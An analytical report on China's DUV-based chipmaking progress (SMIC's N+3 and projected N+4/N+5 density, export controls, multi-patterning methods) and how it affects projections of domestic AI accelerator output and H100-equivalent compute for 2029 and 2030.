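# Chinese lithography and chip-process progress: how it changes projections of AI chip output and training compute for 2029 and 2030

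## The projection to be made and the machines it depends on

China makes its own artificial-intelligence (AI) chips without the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines for production, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use the previous generation of machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and run the same wafer through them several times where a single pass would blur the pattern. The method works, but it takes more machine time and spoils more chips, and nobody outside the factories knows exactly how much time or how many chips are lost.

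The projection estimates how much AI compute China can manufacture in 2029 and in 2030. Compute here means the number of AI accelerators (chips for the huge matrix multiplications that AI models require) multiplied by the operations per second that each can perform. To be useful, the projection must also show how much the total changes if Chinese lithography, the printing of circuits with light, advances faster or slower than expected. The total may change less than the public attention to lithography suggests, because accelerators also need other scarce inputs, especially memory.

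Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the arithmetic throughput of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 23 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia. But much of Huawei's production so far has contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found compute dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2024 through another firm, Sophgo. Because such stockpiles run out, an estimate for 2029 has to start from what Chinese factories can do themselves rather than from recent output.

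### From wafer to accelerator

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern factories, on which the manufacturer builds many copies of a circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is a die. A logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. They surround these with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic quickly. The logic and memory sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and the finished assembly is the package. "Chip" can mean either a die or a package, but production figures for accelerators count packages. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, and the version with HBM has four stacks.

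ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes how a factory builds one layer of a chip. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive varnish. The scanner prints the pattern. The factory then bakes and develops the resist, etches away the excess material, implants ions in some layers to tune the silicon's electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist. It repeats this cycle for every layer, and turning a blank wafer into a finished chip can take up to six months. A wafer that enters the factory in the autumn of 2029 will therefore probably count towards output for 2030.

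The scanner works rather like a slide projector that shrinks the slide. A mask carries the blueprint of one layer. Light passes through it (in a DUV machine) or bounces off it (in an EUV machine), and lenses or mirrors reduce the image and focus it on the resist. The wafer then shifts, and the machine prints the next field. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature the machine can print:

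CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

CD is the critical dimension, or resolution, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure.

DUV immersion scanners use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k₁ at its minimum of 0.25, the narrowest line they can print is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. The pitch, the distance from one line to the next identical line, is then a little over 71 nm. The standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, reaches a line width of about 10 nm and a pitch of about 20 nm. Production stays somewhat above these limits, but the ratio between the two machines remains about 3.5 to 1. One EUV exposure can therefore replace several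 DUV exposures. ASML, which sells EUV machines, lists fewer masks, fewer process steps and better yield (the share of dies that work) among the benefits.

None of these lengths corresponds to the "7 nm" in the name of a manufacturing process, or node. Node names once followed a dimension of the transistor, but they are now labels that manufacturers choose for each generation. They are loose enough that Epoch AI calls N+3, the newest process of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, a 7 nm node in one passage and a 5–7 nm equivalent in another. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, is a safer basis for comparison. N+3 has about half the density of the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

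### The companies

Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, which Epoch AI puts at about 80 per cent of China's domestic production of AI compute. It increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a maker of chips designed by other firms), for compute dies. Hua Hong is a smaller Chinese foundry group that has mainly worked with older processes. CXMT is China's largest memory manufacturer and has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. ASML supplies lithography scanners to nearly every advanced chip factory in the world. SMEE, in Shanghai, is the best-known Chinese candidate to replace it, though its lithography machines lag far behind. Nvidia designs the accelerators that set the industry standard, and TSMC manufactures them.

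### How the controls came about

EUV machines were the first to be blocked. ASML's Dutch licence to export EUV equipment to China expired unused on 30 June 2019. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Reuters) reported that the Dutch foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence in the following eight weeks, the normal period for considering a renewal. The ministry would not discuss the case. The Dutch "refusal" was therefore a licence that the government let lapse, but ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

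The United States imposed broader controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed of its A100 and H100 to make the A800 and H800, which it shipped legally until Washington revised the thresholds in October 2023. Other US measures apply to chip factories. ASML lists among its risks the limits on what US persons may do to support equipment bound for advanced Chinese fabs, even equipment of non-American origin.

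The Dutch export limits on immersion scanners depend on resolution and overlay. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a ministerial order in the Dutch official gazette, took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires an export licence for a scanner that prints at wavelengths of 193 nm or longer if the scanner can resolve 45 nm or less, with k₁ set at 0.25, and has an overlay value of 1.50 nm or less. At 193 nm, the resolution test requires an aperture of at least 1.07. No lens reaches that in air, so only immersion machines meet the test. Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner places a new pattern on one already on the wafer. Repeated exposures strain overlay most, because each has to fall precisely between the lines of the last. The order therefore covered the machines best suited to making advanced chips without EUV. ASML's affected models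 were the NXT:2000i and its successors, according to a company statement in Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*.

In 2023 the Dutch government also partly revoked ASML's licence to export two of the newest models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which cost €80 million to €90 million each. The formal ban on exporting them to China began on 1 January 2024, according to Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024).

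On 7 September 2024, the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024) extended the licence duty to older scanners with overlay values between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls this a technical change, because the company would now apply to the Dutch government for licences it had previously sought from the American one. A licence requirement is also weaker than a ban. Chinese customers still accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's net sales in 2025, across all its products and services, down from 36.1 per cent in 2024.

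The legislative timeline *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress* dates the first US limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 2 December 2024. The same package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added about 140 names to the Entity List, the US register of organisations subject to special export restrictions. According to Epoch AI, the HBM limits took effect in January 2025, and Chinese buyers stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024.

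Washington has not substantively updated its chip and equipment controls since that package, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, but Congress may soon do so. The MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would apply its own controls to their equipment. The pseudonymous specialist @lithos_graphein writes in the essay *Lithography War* (2026) that the bill would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China, and that the Senate version would also end servicing of those already there. The Dutch foreign ministry objects to the bill's reach beyond US borders.

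On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip-control bills to the annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last that lawmakers needed. The package is not yet law, and until it is settled, a projection for 2029 needs one case in which ASML's engineers still maintain the machines in China and another in which they do not.

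### The unit and the output chain

Accelerators differ widely in performance, so forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). The usual definition, given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. "Dense" excludes the higher speeds that some hardware reaches by skipping zeros. The 8-bit format may be floating-point (FP8) or integer (INT8). The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second (TFLOPS) and the Ascend 950 at about 1,000, so each Ascend 950 counts as 0.505 H100e. The older Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit figure by the H100's, which is 989 TFLOPS.

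Comparing chips across number formats can easily cause a twofold error. The 950 also delivers 2,000 TFLOPS in a 4-bit format, and dividing that by the H100's 8-bit figure counts half an H100 as a whole one. A newer chip can also score lower than an older one. Epoch AI's product mix for 2026 implies that the 910C is worth about 0.79 H100e, well above its successor, largely because its two compute dies measure about 665 mm² each. The unit also doesn't account for memory, networking or software. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so an H100e of Ascend chips probably does less useful work than an actual H100.

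With the unit fixed, the projection becomes a chain of multiplications:

H100e per year = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × package yield × H100e per chip

A manufacturer can assemble no more packages than its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) divided by the amount each package needs. The values below show each step of the chain for 1,000 wafers.

| Step | Value | Basis | Running total |
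|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 143 | Square dies of 400 mm² on a 300 mm wafer, less the incomplete ones at the edge | 143,000 dies |
| Die yield | 50% | Placeholder | 71,500 good dies |
| Dies per chip | 2 | Ascend 950 | 35,750 assemblies |
| Package yield | 80% | Epoch AI's assumption for earlier Ascend chips | 28,600 accelerators |
| H100e per chip | 0.505 | Ascend 950, FP8 | about 14,500 H100e |

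At these settings, a million H100e a year would take about 69,000 wafers, or just under 5,800 wafer starts per month, the industry's unit for factory capacity. The 35,750 assemblies would also need 143,000 HBM stacks. If memory makers could supply only half of those stacks, output would halve, no matter how well the scanners ran.

Lithography affects three terms in the projection. Extra exposures take up scanner time and so reduce the number of wafers, extra process steps create more chances for a defect to ruin a die, and density affects how much arithmetic fits on each chip. Because these terms multiply, a 20 per cent improvement in each would raise output by 73 per cent, provided the memory supply kept pace.

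That condition makes 2028 the dividing year, because Epoch AI treats HBM as the binding limit on Huawei's output until then. Over that period, Chinese memory makers expand and Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. After 2028, the tighter limit may be SMIC's supply of logic wafers, which depends directly on lithography.

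## Finding out how dense a Chinese process is

Most of what outsiders know about SMIC's transistor density comes from laboratories that buy a Huawei phone, remove the processor and cut it open. They can calculate the density from two lengths measured under a microscope, and a projection can use that density instead of the "5 nm" or "7 nm" label.

SMIC has so far brought three 7 nm-class processes into production. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the first, N+1, almost four years before its study *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). N+2 followed in 2023 and N+3 in late 2025, both in Huawei phones. The expected next processes are called N+4 and N+5.

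### The density formula

Logic circuits consist of standard cells, ready-made blocks of equal height and varying width that sit side by side in rows. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches. The gate pitch is the distance between neighboring gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off. A circuit therefore shrinks if the cells become shorter or the gates move closer together.

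The usual formula for transistor density comes from Intel. Its process director, Mark Bohr, proposed it in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* so that customers could compare processes from different manufacturers. It uses two cells found in practically every design. One is the two-input NAND gate, a very simple logic circuit with four transistors. The other is the scan flip-flop, a large cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing. The NAND gate's density counts for 60 per cent and the flip-flop's for 40 per cent, to reflect the mix of small and large cells in typical designs. Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area would not help customers compare processes, because the result depends on design choices such as cache size.

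Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* supplies typical widths: 3 gate pitches for the NAND gate, and 19 for a flip-flop with 32 transistors. Both cells have the same height, so the weighted average reduces to one constant:

0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19 = 0.800 + 0.674 = 1.474

Transistor density = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

If both lengths are in nanometres, multiplying the result by a million gives the density in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). SMIC's N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, so their product is 12,996 nm² and the density is 113.4 MTr/mm². TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for some layers, has the same gate pitch and a cell height of 240 nm, which gives 107.7 MTr/mm². SMIC's process is 5 per cent denser only because its cells are 12 nm shorter.

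The constant holds only for processes that separate neighbouring cells by the width of a single gate. Older processes separate them by the width of two, which makes every cell one gate pitch wider and lowers the constant to 1.24. TSMC's original 7 nm process, N7, has the same gate pitch and cell height as N6, but its wider gaps between cells reduce its density to 90.6. A forecaster who knows the gate pitch and cell height but guesses wrong about the gaps will get the density wrong by almost a fifth.

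The formula also describes a process rather than a finished chip. As WikiChip points out, it omits memory cells, analogue circuits and the space designers leave around hot spots. Designers of fast chips also choose larger cells that drive more current. Angstronomics calculates 137.6 MTr/mm² for the densest cells of TSMC's N5 process but only 92.3 for its high-performance cells, which is close to the average density of Nvidia's H100. Comparing N+3's 113.4 with the H100's average would therefore wrongly suggest that SMIC's process is denser than TSMC's.

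### What the laboratories cut and measured

The public measurements of N+3 come from the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025), by TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified the process from the chip's structure and dimensions. It described N+3 as an evolution of SMIC's 7 nm technology with smaller dimensions, though still significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed the manufacturing sequence, including the pitch of every wiring level and the full set of masks. Only users of TechInsights' platform can see the detailed figures, so the numbers in public debate come largely from SemiAnalysis.

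SemiAnalysis photographed the whole die, which measures about 140 mm², and cut thin cross-sections through its logic and memory for an electron microscope. Cuts in one direction show the cell height and the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current in each transistor, and perpendicular cuts show the gates. The laboratory did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, to compare the two processes directly.

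All three types of processor core in the Kirin had cells 228 nm high. The lowest wiring layer, M0, had a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with about 40 nm on N6, and SMIC needs more patterning steps to print it.

These figures come from a few cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that the smallest dimensions are approximate. On the N6 chip, for example, one wiring layer measured about 43 nm where they expected 40, probably because the wires there were sparse. If N+3's gate pitch were off by 1 nm and its cell height by 3 nm in the same direction, the density would be about 110 or 117 instead of 113.4. The decimal place therefore means little, and a projection can treat N+3 and N6 as equally dense.

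Photographs of whole dies provide a separate check. Ahmad and Wagner report that the gate pitch and the cell height both shrank by 9.5 per cent from N+2 to N+3, so N+2 must have had a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. If N+2 already used the narrow breaks between cells, its density was about 93 MTr/mm², and moving a circuit to N+3 should reduce its area by 18 per cent. If it used the wider breaks, its density was about 78 MTr/mm², and the reduction should be 31 per cent. The mid-sized processor core, whose design hardly changed between the two generations, shrank by about 22 per cent. Some of that reduction probably came from a better layout, so 93 MTr/mm² is the more likely density for N+2.

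The laboratory found only one cell library, or set of standard cells available to designers, in the Kirin, and each transistor in it has two fins. TSMC's N6 also offers a three-fin library, which takes more area but is faster, so designers use it for circuits where speed matters. Ahmad and Wagner attribute SMIC's narrower range to its smaller customer base and China's more limited design software. SMIC may also have a faster library that these cuts missed or that it keeps for accelerators. The Kirin is a phone chip, so applying its density to Ascend accelerators is an assumption.

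### A 5 nm chip that was not

In 2025 a Chinese television channel called the Kirin X90, the processor in a new Huawei laptop, a 5 nm chip. Notebookcheck's *Huawei's newest Kirin X90 chip allegedly manufactured on new SMIC 5 nm* inferred that, if this was true, SMIC had very likely made the chip on its N+3 process. The Standard's *Huawei's new laptop uses older China made chip* described the speculation as widespread. TechInsights then examined the chip, and its *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported in June that SMIC had made it on N+2, a 7 nm process that dated from August 2023.

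A forecaster who trusted the label and assumed the density of TSMC's N5 would have used 137.6 MTr/mm² instead of about 93, which is 48 per cent too high. If the chip had been on N+3, as the rumour implied, the figure would still have been 21 per cent too high.

### The gap with TSMC

Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use TSMC's N3P process. A16 is a coming TSMC process for high-performance data-centre chips, which TSMC now lists for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. The densities of both can be roughly estimated from the improvements TSMC advertises. Angstronomics puts N3E, the predecessor of N3P, at about 215 MTr/mm². AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* lists N3P as 1.04 times as dense, which gives about 224 MTr/mm².

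The estimate for A16 builds on the density of the 2 nm generation. AnandTech lists N2P as 1.15 times as dense as N3E, while TSMC now advertises an increase of around 20 per cent for that generation. A16 adds another 7 to 10 per cent, which gives 265 to 284 MTr/mm². The logic density is probably somewhat higher, because AnandTech's ratios describe a mixed chip that is only half logic, and its memory and analogue parts shrink less.

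| Process | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Density (MTr/mm²) | N+3 = 1 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 | about 93 | 0.82 | Derived from the reported shrinks |
| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 | 107.7 | 0.95 | Measured |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 | 113.4 | 1.00 | Measured |
| TSMC N5 | 51 × 210 | 137.6 | 1.21 | Measured |
| SMIC N+4 | 54 × 198 | 137.8 | 1.22 | Extrapolated by Ahmad and Wagner |
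| SMIC N+5 | 53 × 170 | 163.6 | 1.44 | Extrapolated by Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N3P | – | about 224 | 2.0 | Scaled from N3E |
| TSMC A16 | – | about 265–284 | 2.3–2.5 | Scaled from N3E |

If SMIC reached N+4 by the time Nvidia moved to A16, SMIC's densest process would still be about half as dense as the one Nvidia uses, as it is now. Only the SMIC rows matter for China's own output. The next step in those rows would raise density by 22 per cent, and the one after it by another 19 per cent.

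Power, as well as density, limits how much arithmetic a chip can do. An accelerator turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling can remove only so much. If SMIC fits 22 per cent more transistors into the same area of a chip that already runs at its heat limit, the chip would have to use about 18 per cent less energy per operation to deliver 22 per cent more throughput. A forecaster who scales up an Ascend chip's performance by density alone implicitly assumes this saving.

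TSMC has improved power use along with density. It advertises that N3E runs about 20 per cent faster than N5 at the same power, or uses over 30 per cent less power at the same speed. Adding the smaller step to N3P brings the gain over N5 to roughly 25 per cent more speed, or a third to two-fifths less power. The same arithmetic for A16 gives 58 to 68 per cent less power than N5. These figures rest on TSMC's own claims, and real products may gain less. But N+3 belongs to the generation before N5, so it probably trails N3P and A16 by more than these percentages suggest.

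Measurements of the Kirin 9030 support the same conclusion, although they reflect chip design as well as process. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 W. Much of that difference reflects Apple's skill in designing cores. Apple's M1 from 2020 is a fairer comparison, because its large core also draws about 4.5 W. The M1 core is 57 per cent faster than Huawei's. It does 35 per cent more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design and the number of transistors its designers could use, and the rest of its lead comes from a clock speed about 16 per cent higher. Accelerators consist largely of simple, repeated arithmetic units, so the difference between processes is probably a better guide to them than the difference between phone processors.

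### Why a finer pitch than Intel's is not a better process

The lowest wires (M0) of N+3 are about 10 per cent closer together than those of Intel's 18A process, which have a pitch of 36 nm in Panther Lake processors. The comparison attracted headlines, but a finer M0 pitch raises density only if it allows shorter cells. M0 only connects transistors within a cell, and its pitch does not appear in the density formula.

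N+3's finer M0 pitch made its cells only slightly shorter than N6's. SMIC used most of the reduction in pitch to fit five M0 wires between each cell's power rails, compared with four in N6, which makes the cell easier to connect.

Intel has less need for fine wires because 18A brings power in from the back of the wafer. In N+3, power rails 55 nm wide run along the top and bottom of every cell, taking up more than twice the width of the wires between them. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* explains that moving the rails to the back allows shorter cells and a looser M0 pitch, which also lowers the cost. Intel could use a finer pitch, since 18A supports 32 nm. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38 per cent below that of 18A's densest library, which implies about 184 MTr/mm² for the Intel library.

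### What N+4 and N+5 would have to change

Ahmad and Wagner's N+4 gets most of its density from shorter cells. SMIC would go back from five M0 wires per cell to four, and removing one 32.5 nm track from a 228 nm cell leaves about 196 nm, close to their estimate of 198 nm. The transistors have to fit into the shorter cell too, so SMIC would probably have to halve the gap between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC did on N3.

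The wiring above would then have to shrink too. N+3's third wiring layer, M2, has a pitch of 40 nm, so 5.7 lines fit into the height of a cell. Fitting the same number into a 198 nm cell would require a pitch of about 35 nm, and SMIC would have to switch M2 from double to quadruple patterning, a longer sequence of steps that it already uses for M0. The gate pitch would shrink from 57 to 54 nm, which Intel roughly matched without EUV on its 10 nm process. M1, the layer between M0 and M2, has three wires for every two gates. At the same ratio, its pitch would fall to 36 nm, which would probably require quadruple patterning too. SMIC could instead use one wire per gate and relax the pitch to 54 nm, but the cells would then be harder to connect.

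None of these changes is implausible, and other manufacturers have made several of them, but SMIC would need to make them together. Ahmad and Wagner expect moving to N+4 to take longer and cost more than moving from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error in production.

In their scenario, SMIC reaches N+5 by moving the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. The cell height drops to 170 nm, while the gate pitch barely changes, from 54 to 53 nm. The M0 pitch could widen to about 34 nm, so this step would depend less on finer printing than N+4 does. But SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer, align patterns on its back with those on the front, expose the contacts and add metal there. The resulting density of 163.6 MTr/mm² would equal that of Intel's high-performance library on 18A. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel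 18A* calls this "18A-class density", although Intel's densest library would still be denser.

Ahmad and Wagner extrapolated both sets of dimensions and call the extrapolation theoretical. Before TechInsights measured the Kirin 9030's process, SMIC had not published a roadmap that would have identified it. SMIC could choose other dimensions, release a smaller improvement under the name N+4, or skip a step if it obtained EUV machines.

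Huawei's newest phone processor shows no sign of N+4 yet. Bùi reported in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (October 2026) that the chip's compute die still uses N+3 and its cache die N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei claims 55 per cent more density than in the previous chip, but Li (2026) noted in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that the claim is for the same process node. The gain comes from stacking one die on another.

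Huawei's own figures also use a different measure. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) cites a paper by Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, which gives "equivalent" densities of about 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 MTr/mm² for its stacked successor. The Kirin 9030 Pro is not stacked, and its logic cells measure 113.4 MTr/mm². Comparing 238 with the TSMC figures in the table would therefore overstate the density of SMIC's process, because of both the different measure and the stacking.

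N+3 reached the market a little over two years after N+2. At the same pace, N+4 would appear in phones around the beginning of 2028 and N+5 in the spring of 2030, but both steps are harder than the step to N+3. Accelerators need larger dies than phones, so they may have to wait until yields improve. For 2029, a density of 113 MTr/mm² is the safer assumption, and 138 MTr/mm² is a favourable case. N+5 could add little to 2030 output unless SMIC moves faster than it has so far.

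## Printing 7 nm and 5 nm-class layers without EUV

SMIC's output at N+3 or N+4 density depends partly on how many times each wafer has to pass through a scanner. The pitch of each layer largely determines that number.

### What one exposure can print

By the Rayleigh criterion, an immersion scanner can in theory print a pitch of about 71 nm, assuming a k₁ of 0.25. At that k₁, the image has so little contrast that small errors in focus or dose ruin it. A more practical k₁ of about 0.28 gives lines 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm wide, or a pitch of 80 nm. SMIC seems to work to the same limit. Ahmad and Wagner cut open an N+3 chip and measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in the middle wiring layers, M4 to M6, which leading manufacturers design to be just printable in one exposure.

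The layers below are finer. M1, M2 and M3 have pitches of 38, 40 and 44 nm, so SMIC has to double the density of the pattern the scanner prints. Doubling is not enough for M0, which has a pitch of 32.5 nm, because the scanner would have to print a 65 nm pitch. That implies a k₁ of 0.23, which is below the physical minimum. Quadrupling can start from a pitch of 130 nm, which any immersion scanner prints easily.

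M1 is already close to the limit of pitch doubling, because a 38 nm pitch has to start from a printed pitch of 76 nm, or a k₁ of 0.27. In the N+4 process that Ahmad and Wagner extrapolate, M1 shrinks to 36 nm and M2 to 35 nm. Doubling would then have to start from 72 nm for M1 (k₁ = 0.252) and 70 nm for M2 (k₁ = 0.245). Both layers would probably need quadrupling, because a single exposure cannot print below a k₁ of 0.25, which makes doubling barely possible in theory for M1 and impossible for M2.

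Quadrupling the line density of a pattern with a 76 nm pitch would give a pitch of 19 nm, much finer than anything in N+4 or N+5. Optical resolution is therefore unlikely to stop SMIC. Placement errors, yield and cost are more likely obstacles.

### Litho-etch-litho-etch

The most direct way to split a layer is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), which prints it in two passes. The factory first prints every other line, at twice the final pitch, and etches these lines into a hard film. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the remaining lines in the gaps and etches again. A final etch transfers both sets of lines into the material below.

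LELE gives designers a lot of freedom because each exposure can contain bends and lines of different widths. But nothing on the wafer fixes the position of one set of lines relative to the other. If the second exposure lands 2 nm too far to the left, the gap to the left of each of its lines narrows by 2 nm and the gap to the right widens by 2 nm. Three or four exposures can pack the lines even closer, but the lines from each exposure have to fit between those from the others.

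### SADP and SAQP

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this by using the thickness of a film, rather than a second exposure, to set the distance between lines. For a 40 nm pitch, it works roughly like this:

1. The scanner prints sacrificial lines, called mandrels, which repeat every 80 nm. The factory trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. The factory deposits a film 20 nm thick over the tops and sides of the mandrels.
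3. A vertical etch removes the film from all flat surfaces. Only the material on the sidewalls, the spacers, remains.
4. The factory removes the mandrels, leaving two spacers where there was one mandrel.
5. Another etch transfers the spacer pattern into the layer below.
6. One or more cut masks divide the long lines into separate pieces and remove the loops that form around the mandrels' ends.

In wiring layers, the spacers usually mark the insulation between wires rather than the wires, but the principle is the same. Factories can control the thickness of a film more tightly than the position of an exposure, so the spacing is more regular than with LELE.

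SADP restricts chip layout because it makes long parallel lines. Any other shape, such as a wide power rail, needs extra planning or an extra mask. Errors in the mandrels also carry over into the finished pattern. If the mandrels are 1 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 21 and 19 nm.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer steps twice, using the first spacers as mandrels for the second. The scanner prints only one pattern of lines. To reach a 32 nm pitch, a factory can start with mandrels 48 nm wide that repeat every 128 nm. Spacers 16 nm thick turn these into lines at a 64 nm pitch, and a second set of 16 nm spacers halves the pitch to 32 nm.

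Thickness errors in the two films affect the pattern differently. If the first film is 1 nm too thick, two of the four gaps in each repeat grow by 1 nm and another shrinks by 2 nm. If the second is 1 nm too thick, every line grows by 1 nm and two of the four gaps shrink by 2 nm. Engineers call this uneven spacing pitch walking. It is harder to control than in SADP because the factory has to get the mandrel and both films right.

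Ahmad and Wagner inferred the starting pattern for N+3's fins by working backwards from the fin spacing. The spacing in the processor cores fitted either a single 128 nm mandrel pitch or an unusual pattern with two alternating mandrel pitches. A memory block on the same chip had a more complicated sequence of fins, and the single 128 nm pitch explained both areas.

They identified SAQP in M0 partly from the wire widths, which alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. The cross-sections also show some of its drawbacks. The M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those of M1 or M2, and the barrier material lining them collects where they meet the layer below. Some narrowing is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving voids. But barrier material conducts much worse than copper, so a wire with more of it will probably have higher resistance.

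M0 was probably SMIC's first wiring layer to need quadrupling. The reductions that Ahmad and Wagner report imply that N+2's M0 had a pitch of about 40 nm, and its other fine wiring layers were no tighter. But SMIC probably already used quadrupling (SAQP) for N+2's fins. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* attributes to TechInsights the view that fin pitch and gate pitch improved little from N+2 to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements contradict this for the gates. If N+2's fin pitch was close to N+3's 30 to 32 nm, however, it was also too tight for doubling.

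### SALELE

Self-aligned litho-etch-litho-etch (SALELE) combines two exposures with a spacer. The factory prints and etches one set of wire trenches, lines their sidewalls with a spacer, and prints the second set in between. If the second exposure is misaligned towards a trench from the first set, the spacer stops the etch, so the two wires cannot merge. Separate block masks then determine where the wires in each set end.

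Designers can choose the widths of the two groups independently, and the method leaves less unused metal between working wires than SADP does. It needs more masks, normally two for the trenches and two for the blocks. The spacer prevents a short circuit, but a misplaced second exposure can still make a wire too narrow.

### Overlay and edge placement

These methods leave little room for error in N+3's M0. Its wires are about 22 to 24 nm wide at a pitch of 32.5 nm, so only about 10 nm of insulation separates neighbouring wires. The Dutch export rules divide immersion scanners into two groups, one with an overlay of up to 1.5 nm and the other with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. If SMIC printed M0 with LELE, an error of 1.5 nm would take up 15 per cent of the gap, and one of 2.4 nm almost a quarter.

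Scanners often align two patterns to an earlier layer rather than to each other. If the two alignment errors are independent, the error between the patterns is √2 times as large as either one, or 2.1 nm on the better machine and 3.4 nm on the worse one. Errors on real wafers usually exceed the scanner's specification, because etching and stress in deposited films distort the wafers between exposures.

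SAQP removes this problem for the lines but not for the cuts. A cut in M0 has to sever one wire completely without touching the wires on either side. Its edge should fall in the middle of a 10 nm gap, which leaves about 5 nm of room in each direction. Overlay and errors in film thickness and cut size all contribute to edge-placement error, the distance between an edge's intended and actual positions.

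As an illustration, if uneven films shift the wire by 2 nm and errors in the cut's size move its edge by 1.5 nm, an overlay error of 2.4 nm brings the combined error to √(2.4² + 2² + 1.5²), or about 3.5 nm. Reducing the overlay error to 1.5 nm lowers the total to 2.9 nm. A better scanner therefore helps less than its specification suggests, because it doesn't reduce the film error, which is about as large. Each additional mask must meet the same margin on the same wafer, and a failure in any of them can ruin the die.

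Wccftech notes that edge-placement errors become more serious as DUV multi-patterning gets more aggressive, and describes design-technology co-optimisation (DTCO) as a way of containing them. With DTCO, a manufacturer designs the cells and the process together, so it can save area without printing finer lines everywhere. In N+3, for example, Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC shortens the cell by placing the contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, rather than off to the side as in TSMC's N6. But SMIC has now used this placement, as well as two-fin transistors and narrow breaks between cells, so N+4 cannot gain from them again.

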